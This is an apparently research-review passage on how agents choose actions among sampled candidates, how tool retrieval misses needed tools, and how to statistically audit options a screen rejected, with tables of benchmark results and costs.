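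Giving the verifier more candidates did not solve the problem. In a separate test of the first step alone, the researchers increased the number of candidates to 256. The share of problems with a good first step among their candidates rose, but the share for which the verifier kept one rose only slightly, leveled off or fell. The gap between the two shares was still large when the program kept 16 candidates instead of one. Failures were most common where few candidates were good, which is where a working search would be most useful.

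The researchers then tried relying less on the scores. The program drew candidates at random, with chances proportional to e^(score/T), instead of keeping the eight with the highest scores. Raising the *temperature* T makes the scores matter less. At a temperature of 10, a candidate with a score of 0.9 is only 8% more likely to be drawn than one with a score of 0.1, so the scores barely affect the draw. Yet drawing at this temperature kept a good candidate more often than the ranking did, by 6 points on MATH and 11 points on each of the two unfamiliar sets. On GSM8K, where the verifier was better, the gain was under 2 points.

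This can happen if the eight top scorers tend to share one mistake. These gains are for individual selection steps, so we can't infer from them how many more problems a whole search would solve.

Another remedy was to have the model finish each candidate solution once and have the same verifier score the result. This improved selection by about 2 points on GSM8K and MATH and by 2.5 to 6 points on the unfamiliar sets. The gains suggest that the verifier scored finished solutions somewhat more accurately than unfinished ones, but the model must write 64 solutions to choose one step.

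### Choosing an agent's next action

An agent at a command line can use a similar method, called *turn-level best-of-N*. At each turn, a generator model proposes N actions and a selector model picks one. The agent carries it out, and the generator uses the result to propose the next N. The other candidates are never run, so this method needs only one copy of the computer. Choosing among several complete runs needs a fresh copy for each run, which an agent working on somebody's own machine usually doesn't have.

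Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The generators were K2-Horizon, with 375 billion parameters, and Qwen3.6, with 35 billion. Two other models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, served as selectors. They saw the task, the history and the proposed commands, but not the generator's reasoning. The pass rates below combine the results for both selectors, with four attempts per task for each:

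| Generator | Candidates per turn | Pass rate | Average turns | Tokens written, relative to one candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3% | 69.5 | 1 |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9% | 41 | 3.6–3.9 |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7% | 34–37 | 5.6–6.3 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 47.5% | 64.9 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 52.8% | 40 | 5.2–5.7 |
| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 55.2% | 34 | 8.2–8.7 |

Two candidates per turn gave about the same results as one. The gains from four and eight candidates are modest compared with chance variation. If we treat attempts as independent, the standard error is about 2.8 points for K2-Horizon's 4.6-point gain and about 3.2 points for Qwen3.6's 7.7-point gain. Both sides of each comparison used the same tasks, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller. The difference between four and eight candidates for K2-Horizon could easily be due to chance.

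The drop in the number of turns is much clearer. The selectors favored commands that edited files, ran tests or did several things at once over commands that only read. They also rejected malformed commands and, in most settings, repeats of commands that had already failed.

K2-Horizon improved because it got stuck less often. With eight candidates, the share of attempts that ran out of context space fell from 4.2% to 0.1%, but the share that ended in a wrong submission stayed at about a fifth. For Qwen3.6, wrong submissions fell from 44.9% to 34.6%.

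A preference for acting over reading could lead selectors to reject useful inspection steps, since the benefit of reading a file often appears only later. Bhandari and colleagues' data shows little sign of this. They had a language model check runs on 36 of the harder tasks for 28 kinds of bad behavior. The share of runs that skipped inspecting code or documentation rose by 1 to 3 percentage points for K2-Horizon, from 3%, and stayed level or fell for Qwen3.6. Looping fell by 14 to 18 points. However, the checking model was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the two selectors, so its checks may have favored the kinds of action it tends to choose.

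### When choosing is sure to help

Bhandari and colleagues also prove that the selector cannot make the agent worse if the selected actions' *advantage* averages zero or more over all the situations the agent reaches while using the selector. To define the advantage, suppose the agent takes the selected action and then continues with the generator alone. The advantage is its chance of completing the task this way minus its chance if it had used the generator alone from the same situation on.

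The selector can therefore make some harmful choices, as long as its helpful ones outweigh them. Suppose nine choices out of ten raise the chance of success by 1 percentage point and the tenth lowers it by 5. The average change is +0.4 points, so the condition holds. If the tenth lowered it by 10 points, the average would be −0.1 and the condition would fail.

If we don't discount later rewards, the total gain in the success rate equals the sum of the advantages over an average run. Qwen3.6 gained 7.7 points over about 34 turns, an average of about 0.23 points per turn. So a selector can be useful even if most of its choices make little difference.

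The condition is hard to check in advance, because measuring an advantage requires completing the task many times from the same situation. The condition also assumes that the generator completes the rest of the task alone, so a clever first move that the generator couldn't follow up would have a negative advantage, even if a more capable agent could make it work.

### How good does the selector have to be?

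Neither of those selectors was weaker than the generator. Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Harness*, tested different selectors with one small generator, TMAX-9B, on TerminalBench-Lite, another set of command-line tasks. The generator alone succeeded in 50.0% of runs.

| Selector | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| TMAX-9B, seeing all candidates at once | 49.3% | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B, comparing them in pairs | 54.4% | 54.8% |
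| TMAX-9B, trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons | 55.4% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, seeing all candidates at once | 64.6% | 68.0% |

The first and last rows use the same generator and the same form of selection, so the 17-point gap at eight candidates comes from the selector. The small model proposed actions that would have led to success but didn't select them. Half of its runs failed without a selector, and 32% failed when GPT-5.6 Sol chose, so better selection prevented more than a third of the failures. Some of the remaining failures may have occurred because the small model didn't propose a good action, which no selector can fix.

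The gains from self-selection are less certain. The percentages imply 294 runs on 98 tasks, so the rise from 50.0% to 54.8% amounts to 14 more successes, which could be partly luck. But Kang and colleagues repeated the pairwise method in seven other combinations of benchmark, model and agent software, and it never lowered the success rate. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, choosing among its own proposals raised the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron3 Ultra's success rate from 50.9% to 56.2%. The much smaller TMAX-9B went from one success to four in 69 runs on a very hard set of programming tasks.

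Training only partly taught the small model to imitate the stronger one, GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks held out from training, the two picked the same best action 38.5% of the time before training and 57.8% afterwards. Another model reviewed the remaining disagreements. About two thirds of those it considered clear mistakes concerned what a command would do or whether it could run at all, which a selector has to predict when it chooses before execution.

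Verifiers for household robots show a similar need for training. In *Think Twice, Act Once*, Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) worked with simulated robots that choose actions such as "find a tennis racket" or "pick up the racket". Using an off-the-shelf model as the verifier brought no improvement. The researchers then had a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, write mistakes into successful runs, such as trying to pick up the racket before finding it. They trained a verifier on both the original and altered runs.

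The verifier and the agent started from the same 3-billion-parameter model. Average success rose from 65% to 71% on one set of household tasks and from 44% to 49% on another. The second set has only 300 test instructions, so its gain is about 15 more successes.

### Selectors that cost less

A selector stronger than the generator uses too much compute to count as a proxy in the sense used in this report. In Bhandari and colleagues' tests, the selectors wrote 89,000 to 125,000 tokens per attempt when they chose for Qwen3.6, while Qwen3.6 working alone needed 50,000 for the whole task. These counts exclude the text a selector must read at every turn.

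The selectors, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, would also have done better as agents. Public evaluations using different agent software put Kimi-K3's pass rate on the same benchmark at about 88%. Bhandari and colleagues give DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's pass rate as 82% in one place and 90% in another. All of these figures are far above the 55.2% that Qwen3.6 reached with these models choosing its actions. Pairing a weak generator with a strong selector is useful for measuring how many good actions the generator proposes or for producing training data, but it makes little sense as a way to save computation.

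Self-selection needs no stronger model, but it can use many tokens. When TMAX-9B saw all eight candidates at once, it wrote about 600 tokens per run to choose among them, and its results barely improved. Comparing the candidates in pairs took 28 comparisons per turn, and the model wrote about 126,000 tokens per run.

In Kang and colleagues' tests, the selector with the best trade-off between success and token cost answered each comparison with a single token and no reasoning. With TMAX-9B, it succeeded more often than the version that wrote out its reasoning and cut the total token cost by 21% to 24%. With the 4-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of the model, it again cost less than the version with reasoning but succeeded less often.

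A selector trained once can also replace some of the expense of using a strong model at every turn. With its trained selector and eight candidates, TMAX-9B succeeded as often as when it made five full runs and chose among them, at about a third of the token cost. Using the trained selector within each of three runs and then choosing the best run gave it a success rate of 66.3%, close to the 68.0% it reached when GPT-5.6 Sol chose the actions in a single run.

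A weaker model can be a useful judge of finished work. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and lighter model, chose among five complete Terminal-Bench runs by GPT-5.5. This raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%, while perfect choices would have raised it to 92.1%.

Their method averages all 20 possible scores, weighting each by the probability the verifier gives it, instead of using only the most likely score. In one task, where the correct run and a faulty run looked much alike, an ordinary judge with a five-point scale scored the two equally in 88 of 100 trials and scored the correct run higher in the other 12. The weighted average scored the correct run higher in 77 trials and lower in 23. If the ordinary judge had broken its ties with a coin flip, it would have picked the correct run in about 56 trials.

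This judging takes a lot of computation too. The verifier makes each comparison eight times for each of three criteria, so choosing among five runs takes up to 240 evaluations. Raising the repetitions from 1 to 16 increased the share of pairs it ordered correctly from 74.7% to only 77.5%. Kwok and colleagues attribute the shrinking benefit of added repetitions to errors that recur on the harder cases.

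They also tried scoring single actions. Going from one candidate per step to nine raised success from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, a test of tool-using agents, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench. These gains are similar in size to those from the other turn-level experiments.

Judging whole runs can still do harm if the judge is weak. When the 4-billion-parameter version of TMAX chose among three of its own runs, its success rate fell from 38.8% to 34.7%. The drop is about four tasks out of 98, so it may be chance, but the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions both gained from the same procedure.

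### Why the math results and the agent results differ

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. A beam search that keeps one candidate out of eight is the same procedure as turn-level best-of-8, and Yu and colleagues found gains for it too. They found losses when the program kept many solutions and needed only one of them to be right. Kang and colleagues' closest measure to this is the share of tasks solved at least once in three runs. When TMAX-9B chose from the full list of eight, this share fell from 69.4% to 67.3%, although the success rate of single runs rose slightly. The drop is only two tasks, but a weak selector that kept pushing every run toward the same mistake would be expected to cause one. With pairwise comparison, the share rose to 71.4%, and after training to 75.5%. None of the agent experiments measured coverage over close to 32 runs, so agents could still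 show the losses found in math.

The two settings also differ in which errors are easier to undo. In a beam search, a bad pick takes up one place among many, but once the program has dropped every good beginning, it can't get them back. An agent that passes over a useful command can often use it a turn later. If a selector misses a needed command half the time, and the generator proposes it on five turns in a row, the selector will miss it all five times in only about 3% of cases. This assumes that the misses are independent. A selector that consistently scores the command too low would miss it on every turn. A bad pick is more dangerous for an agent than for a math search, because the agent carries it out. For example, installing the wrong package can hinder every later step.

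An agent's selector also has more evidence, because it receives the result of the last command after every turn, while a verifier of unfinished math gets no outside evidence until the solution is complete. This may explain part of the difference, but no experiment has isolated its effect. The selector's strength is the best-supported explanation, because Kang and colleagues varied it while holding the generator, the tasks and the number of candidates fixed.

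The number of candidates also matters. The experiments with command-line agents stopped at eight or nine per turn, while Yu and colleagues' largest searches scored 256 per step, which gave a flawed scorer far more chances to overrate a candidate. But eight samples will usually miss an action that the generator proposes 1% of the time, so the agents' selectors were mostly choosing among fairly common actions. They made agents more reliable by rejecting loops and poor commands, but an unusual action that the task depended on would rarely have been among the candidates.

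## What happens when an agent sees only a retrieved part of its tools?

An agent with a large tool catalog usually sees only the tools that a search returns. If a task needs several tools and the search misses one, the agent often can't finish. In an October 2026 test, an agent limited to 16 retrieved tools succeeded on all 21 tasks where it had every tool it needed, but on only 2 of the 39 where it lacked at least one. Agents that can search again as they work find more of the tools they need, and many of their remaining failures have causes other than missing tools.

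### How a retriever chooses

A retriever scores each tool by how well its name and description match the request, then puts the definitions of the top k tools into the model's prompt.

The simplest retrievers score a tool by the words its description shares with the user's request. BM25, a standard formula of this type, gives more weight to rare words. If a user writes "Convert this video to MP3" and the right tool's description is "Extracts the audio track from a media file", they share no words, so the tool scores zero. A tool that changes one video format into another ranks higher because its description contains "video", although it can't produce an MP3.

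Such mismatches are common. *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ToolRet, a test with about 7,600 requests and 43,000 tools. The overlap in wording between a request and the tools it needed was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for MTEB, a widely used set of search tests.

*Dense* retrievers turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They can connect "MP3" with "audio", but they tend to miss tools that the request doesn't hint at. In an example from *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025), an agent asked to back up a storage account on Microsoft's Azure cloud needs a tool for assigning access roles, whose description has little in common with the request.

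Many of these hidden needs arise because one tool requires another's output. In *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026) examined 1,181 tools made by their company, Arcade, and found that 504 need an identifier that only an earlier call can supply.

### Why recall can hide missing tools

Recall at k gives a retriever partial credit for finding some of the tools a request needs. *Completeness at k* is the share of requests for which every needed tool is among the top k. Partee and colleagues give the example of an agent that must find an issue in Linear, a project tracker, and then edit it. If the retriever returns the editing tool but not the finding tool, recall is 50% but completeness is zero, and the agent can't do the task.

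The gap between recall and completeness widens as requests need more tools, because the risks of missing each tool compound, like risks over the steps of a plan. A retriever with an independent 90% chance of finding each tool returns all six needed tools only 53% of the time. If it always misses exactly one of the six, recall is 83% and completeness is zero.

### Completeness by number of tools

Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, measured this on all 7,961 requests in ToolRet's released data. Each retriever searched only the tools from a request's original dataset, which is easier than searching all 44,453 tools in the catalog.

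The comparison included two general embedding models, bge-base and e5-base, and the first stage of COLT, a retriever trained on tool requests. It also included *decomposition*, in which a language model splits the request into parts and bge-base searches for each, and Graph-of-Skills, which follows links between tools. The table shows completeness at 10:

| Retriever | One tool needed | Two | Three | Four or more |
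|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-base | 67.2% | 42.6% | 16.9% | 12.9% |
| e5-base | 63.5% | 40.5% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| COLT, first stage | 64.2% | 52.5% | 23.4% | 12.9% |
| Decomposition | 66.4% | 45.0% | 23.3% | 16.9% |
| Graph-of-Skills | 58.3% | 25.5% | 9.2% | 7.9% |

More than half of the requests need only one tool, so bge-base's overall score of 50.7% is a poor guide to how it handles the rest. On requests that need several tools, its completeness is 30.3%, although its recall is above 50%. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because a list of ten must include more of the right tools. Single-tool and multi-tool requests also come from the source datasets in different proportions, so they may differ in other ways.

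The retriever bge-base leads or ties for the lead on requests that need one tool, but COLT's first stage and decomposition both beat it on requests that need two or three. A developer who relied on the overall score could easily choose the wrong retriever for an agent that does multi-step work.

### Six ways to search a catalog

Zhang's main comparison used two sets of tasks that nearly always need several tools. AppWorld simulates everyday apps. Its 345 test requests each need between 2 and 12 of 456 functions, with a median of six. MCP-Bench has 103 tasks and 257 tools from 28 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting tools to agents. The table gives completeness at 16, with recall at 16 in parentheses:

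| Method | How it finds tools | AppWorld | MCP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Matches words | 0% (18.8%) | 12.6% (39.5%) |
| bge-base | Compares embeddings | 2.0% (19.0%) | 27.2% (67.6%) |
| e5-base | Compares embeddings | 6.4% (33.6%) | 33.0% (71.7%) |
| Decomposition | Splits the request, then searches for each part | 3.5% (41.7%) | 35.9% (77.6%) |
| MCP-Zero | Has a model describe the server and operation it needs, then matches servers before tools | 0% (23.4%) | 24.3% (63.8%) |
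| Graph-of-Skills | Follows links from tools that produce a value to tools that use it | 9.6% (36.6%) | 24.3% (53.6%) |
| AnyTool | Has a model browse the catalog, app by app | 30.1% (75.7%) | 39.8% (78.3%) |
| COLT | Learns from labelled requests which tools belong together | 32.8% (70.2%) | 58.3% (88.7%) |
| HYSET, simplified | Learns to predict whole sets of tools | 0% (21.3%) | 3.9% (14.8%) |

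Recall can improve much more than completeness. On AppWorld, decomposition more than doubled bge-base's recall but raised completeness by only 1.5 percentage points.

MCP-Zero and HYSET may do better than these figures suggest. MCP-Zero normally requests one tool at a time while the agent works, but in this test it had to request everything at once. It usually made a single request on AppWorld and never returned more than 12 functions. HYSET ran without part of its training method because the code for that part was unavailable. The embedding models were also fairly small, and larger ones do better on ToolRet.

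The MCP-Bench figures are less certain than AppWorld's. MCP-Bench doesn't list the tools each task needs, so Zhang took them from the task's written plan. But a different set of tools might also complete the task.

### What the two best methods cost

COLT makes no language-model calls when it searches, but it first needs training on requests labelled with the tools they need. For AppWorld, it trained on 90 labelled requests, and another 57 were used to select the best version. For MCP-Bench, it trained on about 75. AnyTool needs no training, but it made a median of 31 model calls per request on AppWorld and 38 on MCP-Bench. These calls took 90,000 to 100,000 tokens and about five minutes per request.

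On AppWorld, the difference between COLT and AnyTool was within the margin of error. COLT completed 58.9% of the standard requests but only 17.1% of a harder set, while AnyTool completed 42.6% and 22.7%. COLT was clearly ahead on MCP-Bench overall, but AnyTool found the full set of tools for five of the 18 tasks that spanned three servers, and COLT for three. Learning from about 90 examples may therefore help most with requests that resemble those examples.

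AnyTool's results also depend on the model that does the browsing, which was DeepSeek-V3.2 throughout. The choice of model could make a large difference. *GatewayBench* (2026) tested agents on 524 tasks with more than 11,000 irrelevant tools. Zhang quotes its finding that replacing GPT-5.4 with the older GPT-5.1 lowered success by 37.6 points when the agent had to find tools step by step, but by 11.9 points when it could see them all.

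### How each method fails

COLT often ranks the tools it misses just below the cutoff. On AppWorld, 58% of the functions it missed ranked 17th to 50th, and on MCP-Bench 90% did. A longer shortlist, or a second model that reranks the top 50, could recover many of them.

AnyTool tends to stop searching too early. In 162 of its 241 incomplete AppWorld results, it found the functions that the request named but not all the functions that supply their inputs. In three quarters of all its searches, it returned fewer than 16 functions, so it could have returned more.

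The word-matching, embedding and graph methods usually missed a function that the request asked for directly. They also missed inputs more often than these counts show, because Zhang classified any result that lacked a requested function under that failure alone. On MCP-Bench, no tool declares what it returns, so Graph-of-Skills couldn't work out from the definitions which tools supply inputs to others and had to rely on links that a language model suggested.

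### Does an incomplete set make the agent fail?

Zhang ran an AppWorld agent twice on 60 randomly chosen tasks, once with COLT's top 16 functions and once with exactly the functions the task needed. Both runs used DeepSeek-V3.2 and allowed up to 50 steps.

| Tasks | Succeeded with COLT's 16 | Succeeded with the right functions |
|---|---|---|
| 21 where COLT's set was complete | 21 | 20 |
| 39 where it was incomplete | 2 | 26 |

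The last column shows that the missing functions mattered much more than the difficulty of the 39 tasks. Those tasks were somewhat harder, since even with the right functions the agent solved only two thirds of them, compared with 20 of the other 21. But the reported totals imply that 25 of the 39 succeeded only with the right functions. Another 12 failed with or without them, so they had some other obstacle.

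The list of right functions differed from COLT's list in two ways: it included the functions COLT had missed and left out the irrelevant ones. The irrelevant functions probably did little harm, since the agent solved all 21 tasks where COLT's list was complete but contained extra functions. Those tasks were easier, though, and extra functions might cause more trouble on hard ones.

The test also doesn't show whether the agent could have recovered by searching again, because Zhang removed all other functions from the environment except a few that supply the user's details. With COLT's list, the agent got an unavailable-function error in 30 of the 60 runs, compared with 8 when it had the right functions. It also took a median of 32 steps instead of 19 and used about twice as many prompt tokens. An agent with a search tool might have used some of those steps to find what was missing.

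Shi and colleagues had found a similar effect in 2025 on an earlier test, ToolBench. Agents' pass rates fell substantially when retrieved tools replaced the ones that ToolBench's makers had chosen for each task. The study's language models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the drop may not apply to current agents.

### When the agent can search for itself

TheMCPCompany gives a more favorable picture of retrieval. It simulates a software company with more than 18,000 tools, nearly 17,000 of them for Azure. The agent writes its own queries and can search as often as it likes. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues compared this with giving the agent a small set of tools known to be sufficient, on 175 office and programming tasks:

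| Model | Recall of its searches | Success with search | Success with the right tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.7% | 42.3% | 44.6% |
| o3 | 53.1% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 69.7% | 39.4% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.0% | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.9% | 27.4% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32.8% | 22.9% | 38.9% |

All of these models are from 2025. GPT-5's score dropped only a little when it had to search for tools, while GPT-5-mini's dropped 16 points. Opus 4.1 had the best recall but a larger drop than GPT-5, so recall alone doesn't explain the differences. An agent can also finish a task without every tool in the reference set, so low recall doesn't always mean it missed a tool it needed.

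The researchers then examined the 24 tasks that GPT-4.1 failed when it had to search for tools but completed when given the right ones. In half of them, it found the correct tools but didn't follow the instructions. For example, it deleted only some of the code repositories when told to delete all of them. The researchers classed another third of the failures as wrong tools and three (12.5%) as missed tools.

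That last category covers only cases where the agent said it couldn't find a tool and gave up, but some of the eight wrong-tool failures also look like omissions. In one pattern, the agent needed to send a direct message but first found a tool for posting to a channel, and used that. If all eight count as omissions, the total is 11 of the 24 failures. That would be close to the share in LiveMCPBench, a test with 527 tools on live servers, where retrieval errors caused nearly half of all failures according to Partee and colleagues.

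Some of the 24 failures may also be due to chance. Going by the success rates, GPT-4.1 completed 48 tasks with search and 63 when given the right tools. The difference is only 15, so about nine tasks must have succeeded with search and failed with the right tools. Search is unlikely to have helped on all nine, so results probably vary a good deal between repeated runs of the same task. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues suggest that the agent may also fail when search finds the correct tools because the search results lengthen the prompt and make instructions harder to follow.

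Search and reasoning failures can occur in the same task. In one Azure task, a web app was stuck because its database used the wrong version of an interface. GPT-5 didn't find the tool for reading the app's logs, assumed without evidence that the problem was access rights, and kept changing settings until its budget ran out. Opus 4.1 identified the cause but changed the app's configuration instead of the database's, which didn't help. No model solved more than one of the seven complex Azure tasks.

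### Searching more than once

Repeated search helps because the agent learns what it needs as it works. MCP-Zero is based on this idea, and TheMCPCompany gives some evidence for it. A single search using the task description found 16.2% of the reference tools in its top 20 results. GPT-4.1, writing its own queries, found 44.9% while retrieving an average of 13.5 tools.

In one run, the agent found a tool for sending a message, saw that it required a username, and searched for a tool to look one up. GPT-5 often searched for such supporting tools as soon as it read a tool's definition. GPT-4.1 tended to search only after a call had failed, which uses an extra call and could be risky if the failed call has side effects.

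Partee and colleagues evaluated a similar system that their company sells. The agent describes one or more tasks, and the system returns five tool definitions for each. In 304 of 327 sessions with the coding agent Codex, the first search found every tool the workflow required. In the other 23, it missed a total of 24 required calls. Of these, 10 turned up in later searches and 13 never did. The company attributes only one miss to its ranking and most of the others to the agent not asking for what it needed.

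This 93% success rate comes from a catalog of only 100 tools, not the company's full catalog of about 8,200. On ToolRet, where it searched more than 44,000 tools, the same system scored 45.2% on completeness at 10, compared with 28.8% for BM25. Both results are the vendor's own.

Extra searches can also use more input than they save. Sessions with one search used a median of 28% less input than sessions that showed all 100 tools throughout, but those with three searches used 32% more. The agents completed about as many workflows either way.

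### Training on the catalog

Training can teach a retriever that two tools belong together even when their descriptions have little in common. COLT's results suggest that fewer than 100 labelled requests can make a large difference. Shi and colleagues trained retrievers on more than 200,000 examples from other tool datasets, which improved both retrieval and the agents' pass rates.

The drawback is that existing labels may not cover new tools. Arcade's catalog can change daily, and each customer can add private tools. Arcade trains its models on examples of tasks and matching tools, but not on its customers' own catalogs. A team with a stable set of tools and a record of past requests can more easily use a method like COLT.

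### Showing every tool

An agent that sees every tool can't lose one in retrieval. Zhang calculated that the definitions of all the tools would take 64,874 tokens for AppWorld and 59,278 for MCP-Bench, but didn't test an agent that sees them all. Either total would fit in DeepSeek-V3.2's context, and both are smaller than the number of tokens AnyTool uses for one search on either set of tasks.

But the agent must resend the definitions at every step. Over the 19 steps of a typical AppWorld run with the right functions, they would add about 1.2 million tokens. Providers usually charge about a tenth of the normal price for repeated text, so this would cost roughly as much as 180,000 tokens at the normal price.

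Larger catalogs are impossible to show in full. Arcade's full set of tools takes about 1.76 million tokens, more than fits in the context window of any model in its evaluation. Showing every tool is cheaper than retrieving some when the catalog is very small, below about 25 to 28 tools in Partee and colleagues' cost model.

Between those extremes, the outcome depends on how well a model picks from a long list. *HumanMCP* (2026) found that with more than 2,000 tools, searching by meaning worked significantly better than either keyword search or putting the whole list in the prompt. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that tool search raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 79.5% to 88.1% in internal tests. This gain was smaller than the older Opus 4's, described in the first section, which may mean that newer models handle long lists better.

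OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, compares the two approaches on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers. Accuracy was the same, and tool search used 47% fewer tokens. With tool search, the model always sees a short list of the available tools and looks up a full definition only when it needs one. It doesn't have to guess the right search terms to find out that a tool exists, though a short entry may not show what the tool can do.

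Neither company reports how often its search missed a needed tool. Microsoft has published recall for its own tool search on the ToolRet benchmark. Partee and colleagues quote it as an average of 42.3% across three categories of tools, compared with 28.4% for BM25. Recall gives partial credit when a search finds only some of the needed tools, so it doesn't show how often an agent would have all of them.

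## How can one find out what a screen has missed?

An agent's logs contain results for the options it tried but not for the ones its screen rejected. To find out what the screen missed, an evaluator has to examine some of the rejected options, which takes effort the screen was meant to save. Checking a few hundred at random can rule out frequent misses but will usually miss a single rare option, even if that option matters more than all the others combined.

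### What the logs leave out

Suppose a screen shows an agent five of 1,000 tools for each request, and the agent completes 90% of its tasks. The logs don't show whether another tool would have worked for some of the failed tasks or done the successful ones better. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) points out that the log of a system that never chooses certain actions contains no information about their rewards. More logs from the same screen would have the same gaps.

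### Evaluating everything on a small problem

If a problem is small enough, the evaluator can calculate every option's value and compare the best ones with the shortlist. In Game24, a program can check every first step. For their 50-city maps, Qian and colleagues used an exact solver, which looks for the shortest set of links that gives each city two neighbors. If the links form separate loops, the solver forbids those loops and tries again until the links form a single loop.

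This test also reveals good options that the agent never generated, which a test limited to the agent's own candidates can't do. But a small problem may not contain the rare options that cause trouble in a large one. The screen may also be less strict on a small problem, since keeping 10 tools out of 50 rejects a much smaller share than keeping 10 out of 10,000.

### Swapping in the right shortlist

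The evaluator can also run the agent twice on the same tasks, once with its own shortlist and once with a shortlist known to contain everything it needs. The difference in success shows how much the screen's misses affect the final result.

In Zhang's AppWorld test, described in the previous section, the two tool lists led to different outcomes on 27 of 60 tasks, and the right tools did better on 25 of them. If the lists were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about six times in a million.

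Dropping the irrelevant options may account for part of the difference. A third run that adds the missing options but drops nothing would separate the two effects. The test only works when someone knows a correct shortlist. It also understates the importance of an option that the agent can't use well.

### Finishing the discarded branches

When a search fails, the evaluator can tell a generation failure from a selection failure by completing each candidate several times. Yu and colleagues did this with 4 completions, or *rollouts*, per candidate on GSM8K and 16 on MATH. They counted a candidate as valid if at least one rollout reached the right answer.

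With few rollouts, a good candidate can look worthless. If a candidate leads to the right answer 5% of the time, the chance that at least one rollout succeeds is only 19% with 4 rollouts and 56% with 16. When the search discards such a candidate and its rollouts all fail, the selection failure looks like a generation failure, as if the search had never produced a good candidate.

The opposite error can occur when there are many candidates. Suppose a search keeps 8 of 64 equally poor candidates, and each rollout has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the right answer. With 16 rollouts per candidate, there is about a 52% chance that at least one discarded candidate succeeds and none of the kept ones does. The test would then count this as the verifier discarding a valid candidate, although that candidate was no better than the ones kept.

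A better approach is to estimate how often each candidate succeeds and compare the best discarded candidate with the best one kept. The highest estimates will tend to be too high (the optimizer's curse), so the evaluator should run fresh rollouts on the candidates that look best before measuring the gap.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies the related problem of deciding which prompts to sample further when a few samples have revealed no failure. Its method ranks the prompts using those first results and the structure that prompts share. A similar ranking could direct extra rollouts to the candidates that the screen is most likely to have misjudged.

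The evaluator should also assign each failure to the earliest step at which no valid candidates remained. Once a search has discarded them all, later steps will usually have none to keep, so those steps would look like generation failures.

A selection test leaves out runs that never had a valid option to lose. In one of Qian and colleagues' tests of their pruning rule, five search programs each attempted 100 Game24 puzzles. In 473 runs, the program inspected at least one position with a valid option, and in 461 of those (97.5%) it kept a valid option at every such position. The other 27 runs never reached such a position. Leaving them out is correct for measuring selection, but the 461 runs in which the program kept a valid option throughout are only 92.2% of all 500.

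### Auditing a random sample

For many real tasks, nobody knows the right shortlist, and there are too many rejected options to evaluate them all. The evaluator can then check a random sample. Suppose a screen has rejected 10,000 options, and the evaluator fully evaluates 300 of them and finds no good ones. If a share p of the rejected options were good, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)^300

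This equals 5% when p is about 1%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the rejected options are good, so there could still be about 100 good ones among them. The *rule of three* is a shortcut for this calculation. If n random checks find no good options, the 95% upper bound on the share of good ones is about 3/n.

The bound does not estimate how many good options remain, which could be 50 or none. According to *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), the average of n samples is almost always zero when an event is much rarer than 1/n, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20.

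The evaluator would have to check about 2,600 of the 10,000 options to lower the bound from 100 good options to 10, and 9,500 to have a 95% chance of finding a good option if there were only one. If the original 300 checks had found three good options, the best estimate of the total would be 100, with a 95% range of about 20 to 290.

These figures assume that a full evaluation always recognizes a good option. If it does so only 70% of the time, the bound after 300 checks that find no good options rises to about 1.4%. The audit also covers only options in the candidate set. To look for good options that the agent never generated, the evaluator needs options from another source, such as a stronger model or a human expert.

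### Checking likely misses more often

An audit can find more of the good options a screen missed by concentrating on the rejected options most likely to be good, such as those ranked just below the cutoff. To correct for the uneven sampling, the evaluator uses *inverse-probability weighting*, counting each good option found as 1/π options, where π was its chance of being checked.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 rejected options were near the cutoff. The evaluator checks 200 of these and 100 of the other 9,000. Each good option found near the cutoff counts as 5 (1,000 / 200), and each one found elsewhere counts as 90 (9,000 / 100). If the audit finds eight good options near the cutoff and one elsewhere, the screen rejected an estimated 8 × 5 + 1 × 90 = 130 good options.

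The table shows the standard error of the estimate, its typical distance from the truth, when 50 good options remain:

| Where the 50 good options are | 300 checks spread evenly | 200 near the cutoff, 100 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 45 near the cutoff, 5 elsewhere | 40 | 25 |
| 5 near the cutoff, 45 elsewhere | 40 | 63 |

In the first case, an even audit also has about a 22% chance of finding none of the 50, while the uneven one almost always finds some. But if the scorer ranks most good options far below the cutoff, the uneven audit gives a worse estimate than an even one.

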